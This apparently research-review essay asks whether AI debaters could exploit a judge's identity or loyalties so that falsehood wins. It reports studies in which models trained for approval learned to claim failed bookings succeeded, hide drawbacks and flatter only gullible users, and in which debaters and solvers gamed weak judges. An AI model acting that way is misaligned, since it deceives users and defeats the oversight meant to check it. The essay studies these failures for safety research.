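Pat expects high returns from 35% of funds overall, and Oscar expects them from 64%. Each will reject a story that makes high returns rarer than he expects. The boldest story Oscar will accept is that all good funds and 40% of bad ones have high returns. It raises his confidence that the fund is good to 62.5%, but raises Pat's to only 38%. Pat will accept a bolder story, in which only about 19% of bad funds have high returns, and it raises his confidence to 57%. The broker can therefore sell to both investors by sending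 each a different private message, but could not sell to both with a single message.

In a variant of the example, Pat starts at 25% and would have bought the fund if nobody had spoken to him. The message that persuades Oscar leads Pat not to buy it.

This gain from tailoring is derived from theory, and an honest broker with a good fund could get it too. Private messages don't favour falsehood in themselves. In a debate, the false side's advantage would come from the judge's prior belief.

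These persuaders all work with facts that the listener already has. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), the persuader instead decides what the listener will find out. The paper uses Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the speaker commits in advance to a rule for revealing information and the listener interprets each message correctly. Such a listener's belief, averaged over all the messages he might receive, equals his prior belief, so the speaker can't push him one way every time. But revealing only part of the information can still serve the speaker better than revealing all of it.

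The true side may also have reason to withhold information. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) analyses a contest between a well-meaning speaker who supplies data and a biased one who interprets them. The well-meaning speaker must balance the precision of the data against the risk of misinterpretation, and disclosing everything can backfire.

### An explanation for every result

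A persuader who offers several stories can move a listener's beliefs in the same direction whatever evidence turns up, which is impossible in Bayesian persuasion. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who speaks before knowing what evidence the listener will see. The listener hears all the stories, sees the evidence, and then adopts the story that fits it best.

Her main example is a politician, Bob, who wants voters to regard him as the rightful president whatever the official result. Official sources tell voters that the count is almost always right. Bob's party tells them that if he really wins, the count will almost certainly be wrong, and that if he really loses, the announced winner will be random.

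A voter might start out 70% sure that Bob will be the rightful winner. If officials declare him the winner, the story of a fair count fits best, and her belief rises to over 99%. If they declare that he lost, the conspiracy theory fits best, and her belief rises to 82%. If she instead starts at 30%, the same two stories lower her belief to below 1% after either result. The effect reverses at a prior belief of one third.

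Aina proves that when there are only two possible answers and two possible results, any two stories that draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence can polarise listeners. Listeners whose initial confidence in one answer is above some threshold become more confident in it whatever the result, and listeners below the threshold become more confident in the other answer. Debaters arguing for opposite answers will often supply such a pair of stories, so the same debate could make a sceptical judge more sceptical and a sympathetic judge more sympathetic, even if neither is protecting an identity.

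Suppose the haulier hears the stories before the hospital announces whether admissions fell. In each story, the probabilities of a fall and no fall must add up to 1. If one story gives a fall 60%, it gives no fall 40%, so a second story must give no fall at least 40% to replace the first if admissions don't fall. The fits of the two stories, each measured on the result it is meant to explain, must therefore add up to at least 1.

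The earlier limit on fit shows how far each side could push him. To make the haulier 80% sure that the rule did nothing after either result, a persuader can use stories with fits of up to 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, and two of these can add up to more than 1. To make him 80% sure that the rule worked, each story's fit can be at most 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, and two of these add up to less than 1. By the same limit, no pair of stories can make him more than 60% sure of this after both results. In a congenial case, these limits favour the true side.

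Listeners near 50% are the easiest to influence. With two answers and two possible results, a persuader with no opponent can lead someone who starts at exactly 50% to any pair of beliefs. Most judges in the story-reading debates run by Michael and colleagues started close to 50%. According to this theory, neutral judges are easy to move in either direction, so experiments with them could show strong persuasion effects without showing whether tailoring favours the false side.

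One of Aina's results suggests that information about the listener may be more useful to the side with the unwelcome answer. In the example, a financial adviser earns commission on the money his clients bet on a rising market, and each client bets a share of their money equal to the probability they give to a rise. Each client has had a good or bad experience with the market, but the adviser doesn't know which. He tells optimists, who start out believing a rise is 70% likely, both that early success predicts later success and that what goes down must come up. The first story persuades the clients with good experiences, the second persuades those with bad ones, and all of them bet everything.

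When he uses the same two stories on pessimists, who start at 30%, they bet nothing. The best pair of stories for them persuades clients with good experiences to bet 43% of their money and those with bad experiences to bet all of it. Given how common he expects each experience to be, the average bet is about 74%. If he knew each client's experience, he could choose one story for each of them and raise the average to 100%. Knowing clients' experiences therefore adds 26 percentage points to the average bet with pessimists and nothing with optimists.

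In a clash case, the true side is in the same position as the adviser with pessimistic clients. Knowing what evidence the judge has already seen could help the true side more than the false side, which would raise r relative to a in the log-odds model. Knowing the judge's identity instead gives the debater a rough idea of what he already believes. The adviser's failure with the pessimists also shows how badly tailoring can go when the persuader misjudges those beliefs.

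Aina's real-world evidence is only suggestive. Before the 2020 American presidential election, Democrats were 10.9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be confident that officials would count their vote accurately, and after the result the gap was 51.7 points. This shift fits her theory, since Donald Trump had spread stories about a rigged vote in advance and most voters expected their own candidate to win. But it also fits identity protection, and Aina acknowledges that a proper test would have to account for wishful thinking.

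### When loyalty outranks the facts

In these theories, the judge's prior belief gives one side its advantage. A theory from computer science treats his values separately from his beliefs. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* describes how people can accept the same arguments but disagree about which ones win. For example, two people may agree that higher taxes would increase equality and discourage enterprise, but if they rank those values differently, they may disagree about whether to raise taxes.

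In a value-based argumentation framework, each argument promotes one value, and some arguments attack others. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. To find what an audience accepts, one accepts every argument that faces no successful attack, removes the arguments these defeat, and repeats with the rest.

In Bench-Capon's example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. The argument that he was right to do so promotes life. A second argument, that he violated Carla's rights, promotes property and attacks the first. A third, that he will compensate her, also promotes property and attacks the second. If an audience ranks life first, the attack on Hal fails. If it ranks property first, the promise of compensation defeats the attack. Both audiences accept that Hal was right, so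 his defender doesn't need to know which value the audience puts first.

Whether the exhaust rule worked is a question of fact. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every reasonable audience ranks above all others, because he regards denying a fact for the sake of another value as wishful thinking. But some judges may still put another value above fact. In *Value-based argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) describe the field as concerned with the social purposes that both beliefs and actions promote. Loyalty to other hauliers could be such a purpose.

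The table applies the framework to the clash case. Each row adds one argument to those above it, and the last two columns give the verdicts of two hauliers who rank fact and loyalty differently.

| Argument added | Value | What it attacks | Fact ranked first | Loyalty ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True side: "The next town had the same inhalers and no rule, and its admissions didn't fall. The rule worked." | Fact | Nothing yet | The rule worked | The rule worked |
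| False side: "To say it worked is to take the council's side against your own trade." | Loyalty | The comparison of the two towns | The rule worked | Not accepted |
| True side: "Hauliers who face the figures do the trade more good than those who hide from them." | Loyalty | The charge of taking the council's side | The rule worked | The rule worked |
| False side: "Tell that to the men who lost their lorries." | Loyalty | The claim that facing the figures does the trade good | The rule worked | Not accepted |

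The haulier who ranks fact first reaches the same verdict throughout, so the debaters gain nothing by tailoring their arguments to his loyalties. By the end he accepts that the rule worked and that saying so means siding with the council.

The haulier who ranks loyalty first changes his verdict with each new argument about loyalty, so whichever side makes the last one wins. More evidence wouldn't help the true side, even against the charge of disloyalty, because he ranks fact below loyalty. The true side has to answer with another argument about loyalty, which is threat reduction.

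In this framework, the false side gains more from tailoring only if it can find more arguments from loyalty that the other side can't answer. That seems likely when the judge's group has spent years opposing the rule, because its members will already have made most of those arguments.

The false side can also dispute the facts, which works even on the haulier who ranks fact first. Suppose it claims that the two hospitals count asthma admissions differently, and the true side insists that they count them the same way. Each claim attacks the other, and both promote fact, so ranking the values can't settle the matter. Bench-Capon allows the person being persuaded to resolve such a conflict however he likes, so the haulier can decide that the comparison proves nothing without putting loyalty above fact.

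The false side therefore only has to keep the judge from settling whether its claim about the hospitals is true, and an invented claim would do if he can't check it. Bench-Capon's remedy is to resolve disputes of fact before making arguments from values. In this debate, the judge would find out how the two hospitals count admissions before either side mentioned councils, neighbours or the haulage trade.

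## Will a persuader rewarded for winning tailor without being told to?

A debater may tailor its arguments because its developers instruct it to, or because tailoring helped it win during training. The second case is harder to control. Debate rewards a model for convincing the judge, however it does so, and could therefore produce tailoring that the developers never wanted.

A persuader rewarded for winning will probably tailor if it meets different judges and can tell them apart. People paid for seeming truthful sent more false messages when the falsehood suited the reader's politics. Language models shown a description of a judge often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. A model trained on users' approval learned to treat suggestible users differently from others. The main experiments on debate training use only one judge, and the debaters have learned to exploit that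 judge's general weaknesses.

### People who earn money for being believed

In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) recruited American social media users to exchange messages about politically charged factual questions, such as whether gun reform had reduced homicides. Each question had two possible answers, and the receiver first reported how likely he thought each one was. The sender, who knew the correct answer, then sent him either that answer or the false one, and the receiver rated how likely the message was to be true.

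Thaler paid some senders according to these ratings and paid others regardless of them. He also varied whether the receiver's party favoured the true answer (a congenial case) or the false one (a clash case). Some senders didn't learn the receiver's party. The table shows the results of this experiment and a second one, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from Thaler's standard errors.

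| Rise in false messages, in percentage points | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Paying senders for high ratings, all cases together | 7.3 (2.4 to 12.2) | 8.5 (4.0 to 13.0) |
| Clash case instead of congenial case, paid senders only | 7.1 (0.8 to 13.4) | 14.5 (5.7 to 23.3) |

In the first experiment, rewarding senders for seeming truthful raised the share of false messages from about 21% to about 29%, and the rise came from clash cases. Senders whose pay didn't depend on the ratings ignored the receiver's party in both experiments.

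A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the reward backfires. Suppose a receiver rates a politically welcome message 65% likely to be true and an unwelcome one 50%. Let b be what the sender would earn for a rating of 100%, and let t be the value she puts on telling the truth. When the truth is unwelcome, she earns 0.15b more by sending the false message, so she lies if 0.15b is greater than t. When the truth is welcome, she earns more by telling it and has no reason to lie. If her pay doesn't depend on the rating, b is zero and she gains nothing by lying.

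Thaler's senders were responding to the receiver's party as well as to his prior belief. They could choose a different message for each prior belief, so Thaler could compare receivers who had the same prior but different politics. The second experiment further separated party from prior belief. Each receiver gave a number that he thought was equally likely to be above or below the correct answer. He then saw messages from a computer, one saying that the answer was higher and one saying that it was lower. An unbiased receiver would have no reason to trust one more than the other, since he thought both equally likely. Receivers nevertheless gave higher ratings to messages that suited their party, and paid senders chose false messages more often when they expected receivers to rate them higher for this reason.

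This helps distinguish identity protection from ordinary learning, which was difficult earlier. It also shows that people anticipate the bias in others and exploit it for money. Senders somewhat overestimated how much party would affect the ratings. A model trained on judges' real verdicts could correct that kind of mistake.

Most senders would pay to learn a receiver's party when the question was political, but not when it was neutral. They used the information to send more false messages. Receivers in the first experiment did not account for this, and rated senders who had paid as just as truthful as those who had not.

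Thaler's senders had only two messages to choose from, so they could not make a true but unwelcome answer easier to accept. They also had no opponent. In the original design for debate, both debaters choose their own answers, and a debater that expects the judge to reject the truth might choose the false answer, as Thaler's senders did. If both debaters do this, nobody argues for the truth. Having an opponent should discourage this, because the opponent could choose the truth and win by exposing the falsehood, but only if the judge will listen to an unwelcome correction.

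### Choosing words that suit the audience

Most debate experiments assign each debater an answer, so the debater can choose only how to argue for it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, gave people a similar choice. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine running an environmental workshop for conservatives and to pick one of two opening messages. The messages were almost identical in content and length, but one used conservative wording and values and the other used liberal ones. Seventy-three percent chose the conservative message.

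Participants who chose the conservative message mostly did so because they expected it to work better. Some said the other message's reference to "greedy corporations" would put conservatives off. Those who rejected the conservative message cared more about staying true to their own beliefs. One thought the conservative message might be more effective in some communities but found it too disingenuous to use.

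Even the people who chose the conservative message felt slightly less comfortable and sincere about it than about the liberal one (3.09 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), though their discomfort was evidently too small to stop them. However, the audience was imaginary, and nobody had to deliver the message or was rewarded for persuading anyone.

People are much less likely to think of tailoring an argument themselves than to say they would use a tailored one they are shown. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe two studies in which Feinberg and Willer asked people to write an argument for their political opponents. Fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. When Feinberg and Willer showed other participants an ordinary text and one reframed to fit the opponents' values, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives judged the reframed text more effective. Of these, 80% of the liberals and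 94% of the conservatives said they would use it, which is about half of all the liberals and four-fifths of all the conservatives.

People therefore seem to fail to tailor mainly because they don't think of it, although a minority also object to doing it. Neither obstacle necessarily stops a model in training. A model writes many different replies, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If a few replies happen to suit the judge and earn a higher reward as a result, the model can learn to tailor without planning to.

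### Models that choose the judge's side

Carro, Mester and colleagues, some of whom later ran the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, tested whether models adapt to a judge before any training in debate. Their paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), covers four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put 300 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer to each model, asking each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which each of the four models stuck to one position, and treated that position as the model's prior belief.

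The researchers then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, its judge was a vindictive person who leaned towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and asked which position it chose to defend. They also asked the same question without describing the judge.

Carro and colleagues found that models given a description of the judge frequently switched from their earlier position to the one the judge seemed likely to favour, in both debate and consultancy. Models rarely switched without a description. If the description made no difference, a gap in switching rates this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries in either format.

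Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect on how often models switched. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. GPT-4o also switched slightly more in debate when it had no description of the judge.

Nobody told the models to agree with the judge, but they were told to win, and the question described the judge's character, which they may have taken as a hint. The experiment shows what models do when someone points out the judge's views, but it doesn't show that they would look for those views unprompted.

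The experiment also can't show whether switching wins debates. The debaters saw the description while writing their arguments, but the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never saw it and was told to be objective. A debater that appealed to a taste for revenge was therefore addressing a judge that hadn't been given that taste.

Since the questions had no correct answers, the results also don't show whether a model would abandon a true answer for a false one. The models changed sides instead of presenting the same side better. A debater with an assigned answer can't change sides, so it would have to use amplification or threat reduction.

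### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater that switches sides to please the judge may be less persuasive if it doesn't believe its new position. Carro and colleagues found that all four models won more debates when they argued for their prior beliefs than against them. The same was true in consultancy. The researchers take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

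Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Each model held a steady position on the questions, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have learned many of the same positions in training. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts after debates and 78% after consultancies, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues concluded that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a large part in its decisions.

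Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that models rating persuasive writing gave higher scores to a bare assertion that matched their training than to a well-crafted argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A judge with this bias would rate debaters as more persuasive when they argued for beliefs it already held.

A separate comparison makes it less likely that models write worse arguments for positions they reject. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one supporting that model's prior belief and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the opposing argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported. By this measure, the arguments that lost more debates were better. Either the ratings don't capture everything that makes an argument persuasive, or the debate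 judge's own beliefs outweighed the quality of the arguments.

If the second explanation is right, the results give little reason to expect a model's beliefs to restrain it. Before a judge with different beliefs, such as the haulier, the debater defending the judge's view might have the advantage, whatever that debater believes.

### What models learn from approval

The models in that experiment had no chance to learn from their verdicts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers updated the model to make well-rated replies more likely, collected new conversations with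 it, and repeated the process.

Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to report success. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. When users asked political questions, it inferred their opinions from the wording and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

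The political conversations come closest to tailoring for a judge's identity. Users had different politics, so the model could please them all only by fitting its answers to each user's apparent opinion. Training strengthened its existing tendency to agree with users.

The clearest test of targeting used therapy-like conversations in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users reward encouragement and others reward sound advice. The first group's backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the second group's suggested independence. The model learned to encourage the first group and give the second sound advice, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

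Training can favour targeting even when indiscriminate flattery would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery raises approval by 0.5 among susceptible users and lowers it by 0.3 among the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, flattering everyone changes average approval by

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.284

Flattering only the susceptible users raises the average reward by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The gain is small, but the model loses nothing with other users, so the reward still favors targeted flattery.

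Targeting is also hard to detect, because the model behaves well with almost everyone. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Training on extra safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

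When Williams and colleagues let the trained models write private reasoning before replying, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. A developer looking for a stated plan to exploit a judge might therefore find only a sincere-looking defence of the argument.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers planted the cues that identified the susceptible ones. Real people may be harder to read and may give different feedback. There was no opponent to warn the users, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate. The experiment does show that reward alone can teach a model to treat people differently based on hints in what it reads about them.

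### One judge's weaknesses

Debate training has so far produced a different kind of exploitation. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. A weaker judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards depended only on the judge's votes, not on the reference answer.

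In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned that the judge favoured long replies, and its replies grew until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising criticism that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but they concede that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real error properly.

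With the limit in place, debate raised the solver's peak accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

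Kenton and colleagues also found that when they prompted the models to behave badly, the training reward overrode the prompt and accuracy still rose. This helps when the reward favours the truth, but if tailoring wins debates, the reward might also override an instruction not to tailor.

Models can also learn to exploit a judge when they have no opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems. Each model had a single judge, which saw the solution but not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In another run, a judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

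Some judges were easier for the models to fool than others. Wang measured how much training raised each judge's rate of accepting wrong answers, as a share of the gap between its initial rate and 100%. For three judges of similar size from different developers, that share ranged from 37% to 85%. Within a family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool. A model can therefore learn weaknesses of its own judge that another judge may not share.

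Neither experiment shows the kind of tailoring that matters for the haulier, because the judge never changed and a debater had nothing to gain from working out who was judging. In the earlier notation, where p(m, r) is how far message m moves reader r, training with one judge keeps r fixed, so the debater only has to find the m that works best on that r for each question. It learns to adapt to each judge only if it meets judges who reward different arguments and has some clue about which one it faces. A judge's identity also gives little reason to care which answer to a mathematics question is correct.

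The two kinds of learning can be hard to distinguish when most judges have something in common. If half of the judges in the invented flattery example were susceptible, flattering everyone would raise average approval by 0.1 (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3), so a debater would gain even if it couldn't tell the judges apart. If a developer hired most of its judges from one profession or political camp, debaters could learn to appeal to that group's loyalties as though these were a general weakness. They would be tailoring to the whole panel without any information about individuals.

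### Reading a judge from text

When susceptible judges are rare, a debater needs to recognise them accurately. Suppose again that 2% are susceptible, and that the model flatters a share h of them and, by mistake, a share f of the others. Its average gain is

0.02 × 0.5 × h − 0.98 × 0.3 × f = 0.01h − 0.294f

This is positive only if h is more than about 29 times f. So a model that flattered 90% of the susceptible judges would have to flatter fewer than about 3% of the others by mistake.

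Models can infer some traits from text alone, at least when the clues are strong. The model trained by Williams and colleagues picked out users from hints in their backgrounds and inferred people's political opinions from how they phrased questions. But another language model had written those hints to convey those traits.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used text that real people had written for other purposes on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers trained one model to search a person's earlier posts and another to turn the most useful ones into a short profile. A third model used the profile to predict whether a given reply would change that person's view.

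Profiles improved the predictions slightly. With a profile, Llama-3.3-70B ranked a persuasive reply above an unpersuasive one 68.3% of the time, up from 65.4%, where guessing would score 50%. A smaller Llama model rose from 56.8% to 61.6%, but GPT-4o mini fell from 64.2% to 63.0%. All three models improved on F1, which is high when a model finds most of the persuasive replies with few false alarms. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.47.

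The profile's contents mattered a good deal. With profiles from three earlier methods of summarising a person's history, GPT-4o mini's F1 was much lower than with no profile. The method by Park and colleagues instead looked for what might matter to the particular argument. For a post on health care, it might check whether the writer values individual autonomy over collective benefit. This resembles the finding by Reinero and colleagues that people's own values are a better guide than the values typical of their party.

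Park and colleagues tested whether inferred profiles help predict persuasion, but did not check the profiles against what the writers would have said about themselves. Their system didn't write any arguments, so the results don't show how much a debater would gain from using such a profile. The people on the forum had invited others to change their minds, and many had left hundreds of earlier posts to search.

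A debate judge may write only a few questions, but these can be revealing. If the haulier asks whether the council counted the jobs lost because of its rule, a debater can guess something about his loyalties, even if the developer has withheld his profile.

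## Do judges who start out opposed to the truth reach it through debate?

Two experiments provide a baseline for measuring what tailoring adds. Each recorded people's answers before and after a debate between AI models that knew nothing about the judges. In both, between a third and a half of the judges who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it much less often.

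This supports the idea that the truth has an advantage in debate, but most judges who started out wrong were still wrong at the end. Neither experiment shows what happens when the truth conflicts with a judge's identity, as it does for the haulier.

### Covid sceptics as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views about Covid-19. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Both groups judged whether claims were true, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

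In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In each consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The models could cite web pages that supported their side, including misinformation, but judges saw only the arguments. The models' instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty".

The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

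| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points, significant |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points, significant |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points, not significant |

Both groups gained about 7 points in accuracy from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy, shown in the last column, is much smaller for sceptics because consultancy made them somewhat more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. Rahman and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's repeated sessions, and in that model the difference between the two leads was not significant (p = 0.13).

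Some of debate's lead over consultancy may also come from practice and selection. Judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well.

### When a lone adviser contradicts the judge

Consultants defended a randomly assigned answer, so the consultancies show how well true and false arguments work without an opponent. The table gives the share of judges who changed their answer, with the number of sessions in brackets.

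| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% (83) | 77.5% (40) | 72.1% (43) |
| Right | Wrong | 50.7% (140) | 60.5% (76) | 39.1% (64) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% (90) | 9.3% (43) | 27.7% (47) |
| Right | Right | 10.4% (135) | 8.8% (68) | 11.9% (67) |

Consultants who contradicted the judge succeeded 24 percentage points more often when they were right. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 36 points if the sessions were independent, but it is probably wider because each judge took part in several sessions.

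Even so, contradiction made judges less accurate overall, because more of them had started out right. Correct consultants won over 62 judges, while incorrect ones misled 71. If a share w of judges starts out wrong, contradicting them all raises accuracy only when

0.747w > 0.507(1 − w)

This requires w to be above about 40%, and here it was 37%.

The quality of the arguments also doesn't explain all of the 24-point gap. Even when the consultant agreed with them, judges who started out wrong changed their answers more often than judges who started out right (18.9% against 10.4%), perhaps because more of them had been guessing. Adjusting for this cuts the truth's advantage to about 15 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 31.

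The same adjustment reduces the gap for sceptics from 33 points to about 17 and leaves the gap for mainstream judges at about 17, so true arguments don't appear to have had a special advantage with sceptics. The groups differed more in how much a consultant could sway them. Among judges who started out wrong, hearing the truth instead of a falsehood made mainstream judges 68 points more likely to switch and sceptics 44 points more likely. Among those who started out right, hearing a falsehood instead of the truth made mainstream judges 52 points more likely to switch and sceptics 27 points more likely.

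Mainstream judges may have trusted an AI adviser with citations more than sceptics did. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure trust, and some of these percentages are based on very few people. But if trust is the reason, a debater on either side could gain a lot by finding a spokesperson sceptics trust.

One transcript shows how a falsehood can suit a sceptic even when nobody has tailored it. The judge was at first 75% confident in the correct answer, that studies had shown air conditioning carrying droplets containing the virus. The consultant blamed poor ventilation instead. The judge asked sensible questions about recirculated air but eventually accepted the consultant's answer, adding that "the spread of covid was over rated", and ended 100% confident in the wrong answer. An opponent could have pointed out that the consultant never explained why recirculated air would be safe.

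### Wrong beliefs about unfamiliar science

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues avoid some of these problems, because each person took part in only one session. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a more specific question on the same subject, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded research. Someone who believed the false general statement would tend to get the specific question wrong too, and about two-thirds of participants gave matching answers.

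Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements under five procedures, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 people. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before joining a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the group of 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the group of 105. Across all three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so the result from the 92 people probably overstates how much a debate improves accuracy.

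Among the 92, those with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with the true one from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the three groups combined, people with the false belief improved from 28% to 44% and people with the true belief from 65% to 70%. People with the false belief had more room to improve, so their larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that debate works better on people who are wrong.

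A judge whose accuracy rises from 28% to 44% has learned a lot, but still picks the false side more often than the true one. If a developer used such judges to train debaters, the debaters arguing for the false side would get most of the rewards.

### What the second debater changes

The next table shows how often judges crossed over in each direction, calculated from the published results of both experiments. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues combine the three groups.

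| Experiment and judges | Procedure | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Consultancy | 49% | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 16% |
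| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected wrong judges no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came from protecting judges who were already right.

This makes sense because the consultancy figures average over honest and misleading advisers. In the Covid experiment, judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when they heard only the truth, but only 45% of the time in a debate, where they also heard a case for their own answer. Among judges who started out right, 51% were misled when they heard only the falsehood, compared with 15% when they also heard the truth. A second debater therefore gives every judge reasons to keep his first answer. This helps judges who started out right, but it also means the false side only has to give the haulier a respectable reason to keep his answer.

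Confident judges were harder to correct. In the Covid debates, among judges who started out wrong, 61.5% of those with confidence of 40% or lower switched to the truth, compared with 33.3% of those with confidence above 70%. After consultancies, 41.9% of the most confident wrong judges switched, which is more than after debates, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Many judges changed their answers, and those who were wrong did so more often than those who were right. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, in which rival persuaders can leave a listener with exactly the beliefs he started with, therefore seems to understate what arguments can do. But it correctly predicts that a judge's initial view still matters after he has heard both sides.

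### A first answer is not an identity

The sceptics in the Covid experiment judged 62% of the claims correctly before any debate, almost as often as the mainstream judges. Many of the claims, such as one about whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, had little to do with what divides the two groups. Sceptics were probably inclined to accept others, such as the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Their average accuracy therefore combines claims where the truth clashed with their views, claims where it suited them, and claims in which they had no stake.

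Carro and colleagues made sure that a wrong general belief pointed towards a wrong specific answer, which separates out the questions on which the truth contradicts what people believe. But they deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, to see how debate works when prior beliefs are weak, and few people's identities depend on such beliefs. The other experiment has people with real commitments but doesn't separate out the questions on which the truth conflicts with them.

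Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so someone could sort the debated claims by whether the true answer supports or undermines the sceptics' views. If debate helped sceptics as much when the truth went against their views as when it supported them, identity would seem less of an obstacle than the earlier research suggests. The estimate would be imprecise, though, because only 216 debates had sceptical judges.

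### Several judges instead of one

A panel might correct a single judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

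p²(3 − 2p)

A panel of judges is a poor safeguard when most of its members hold a false general belief. The majority of three judges would be right 78% of the time if each judge were right 70% of the time, but only 41% of the time if each were right 44% of the time. Similarly, in the real groups, the majority was right after the debate 41.7% of the time when most members held the false general belief, compared with 83.3% when most held the true one.

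Discussion didn't help people either. Groups who talked after the debate became more confident, but their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

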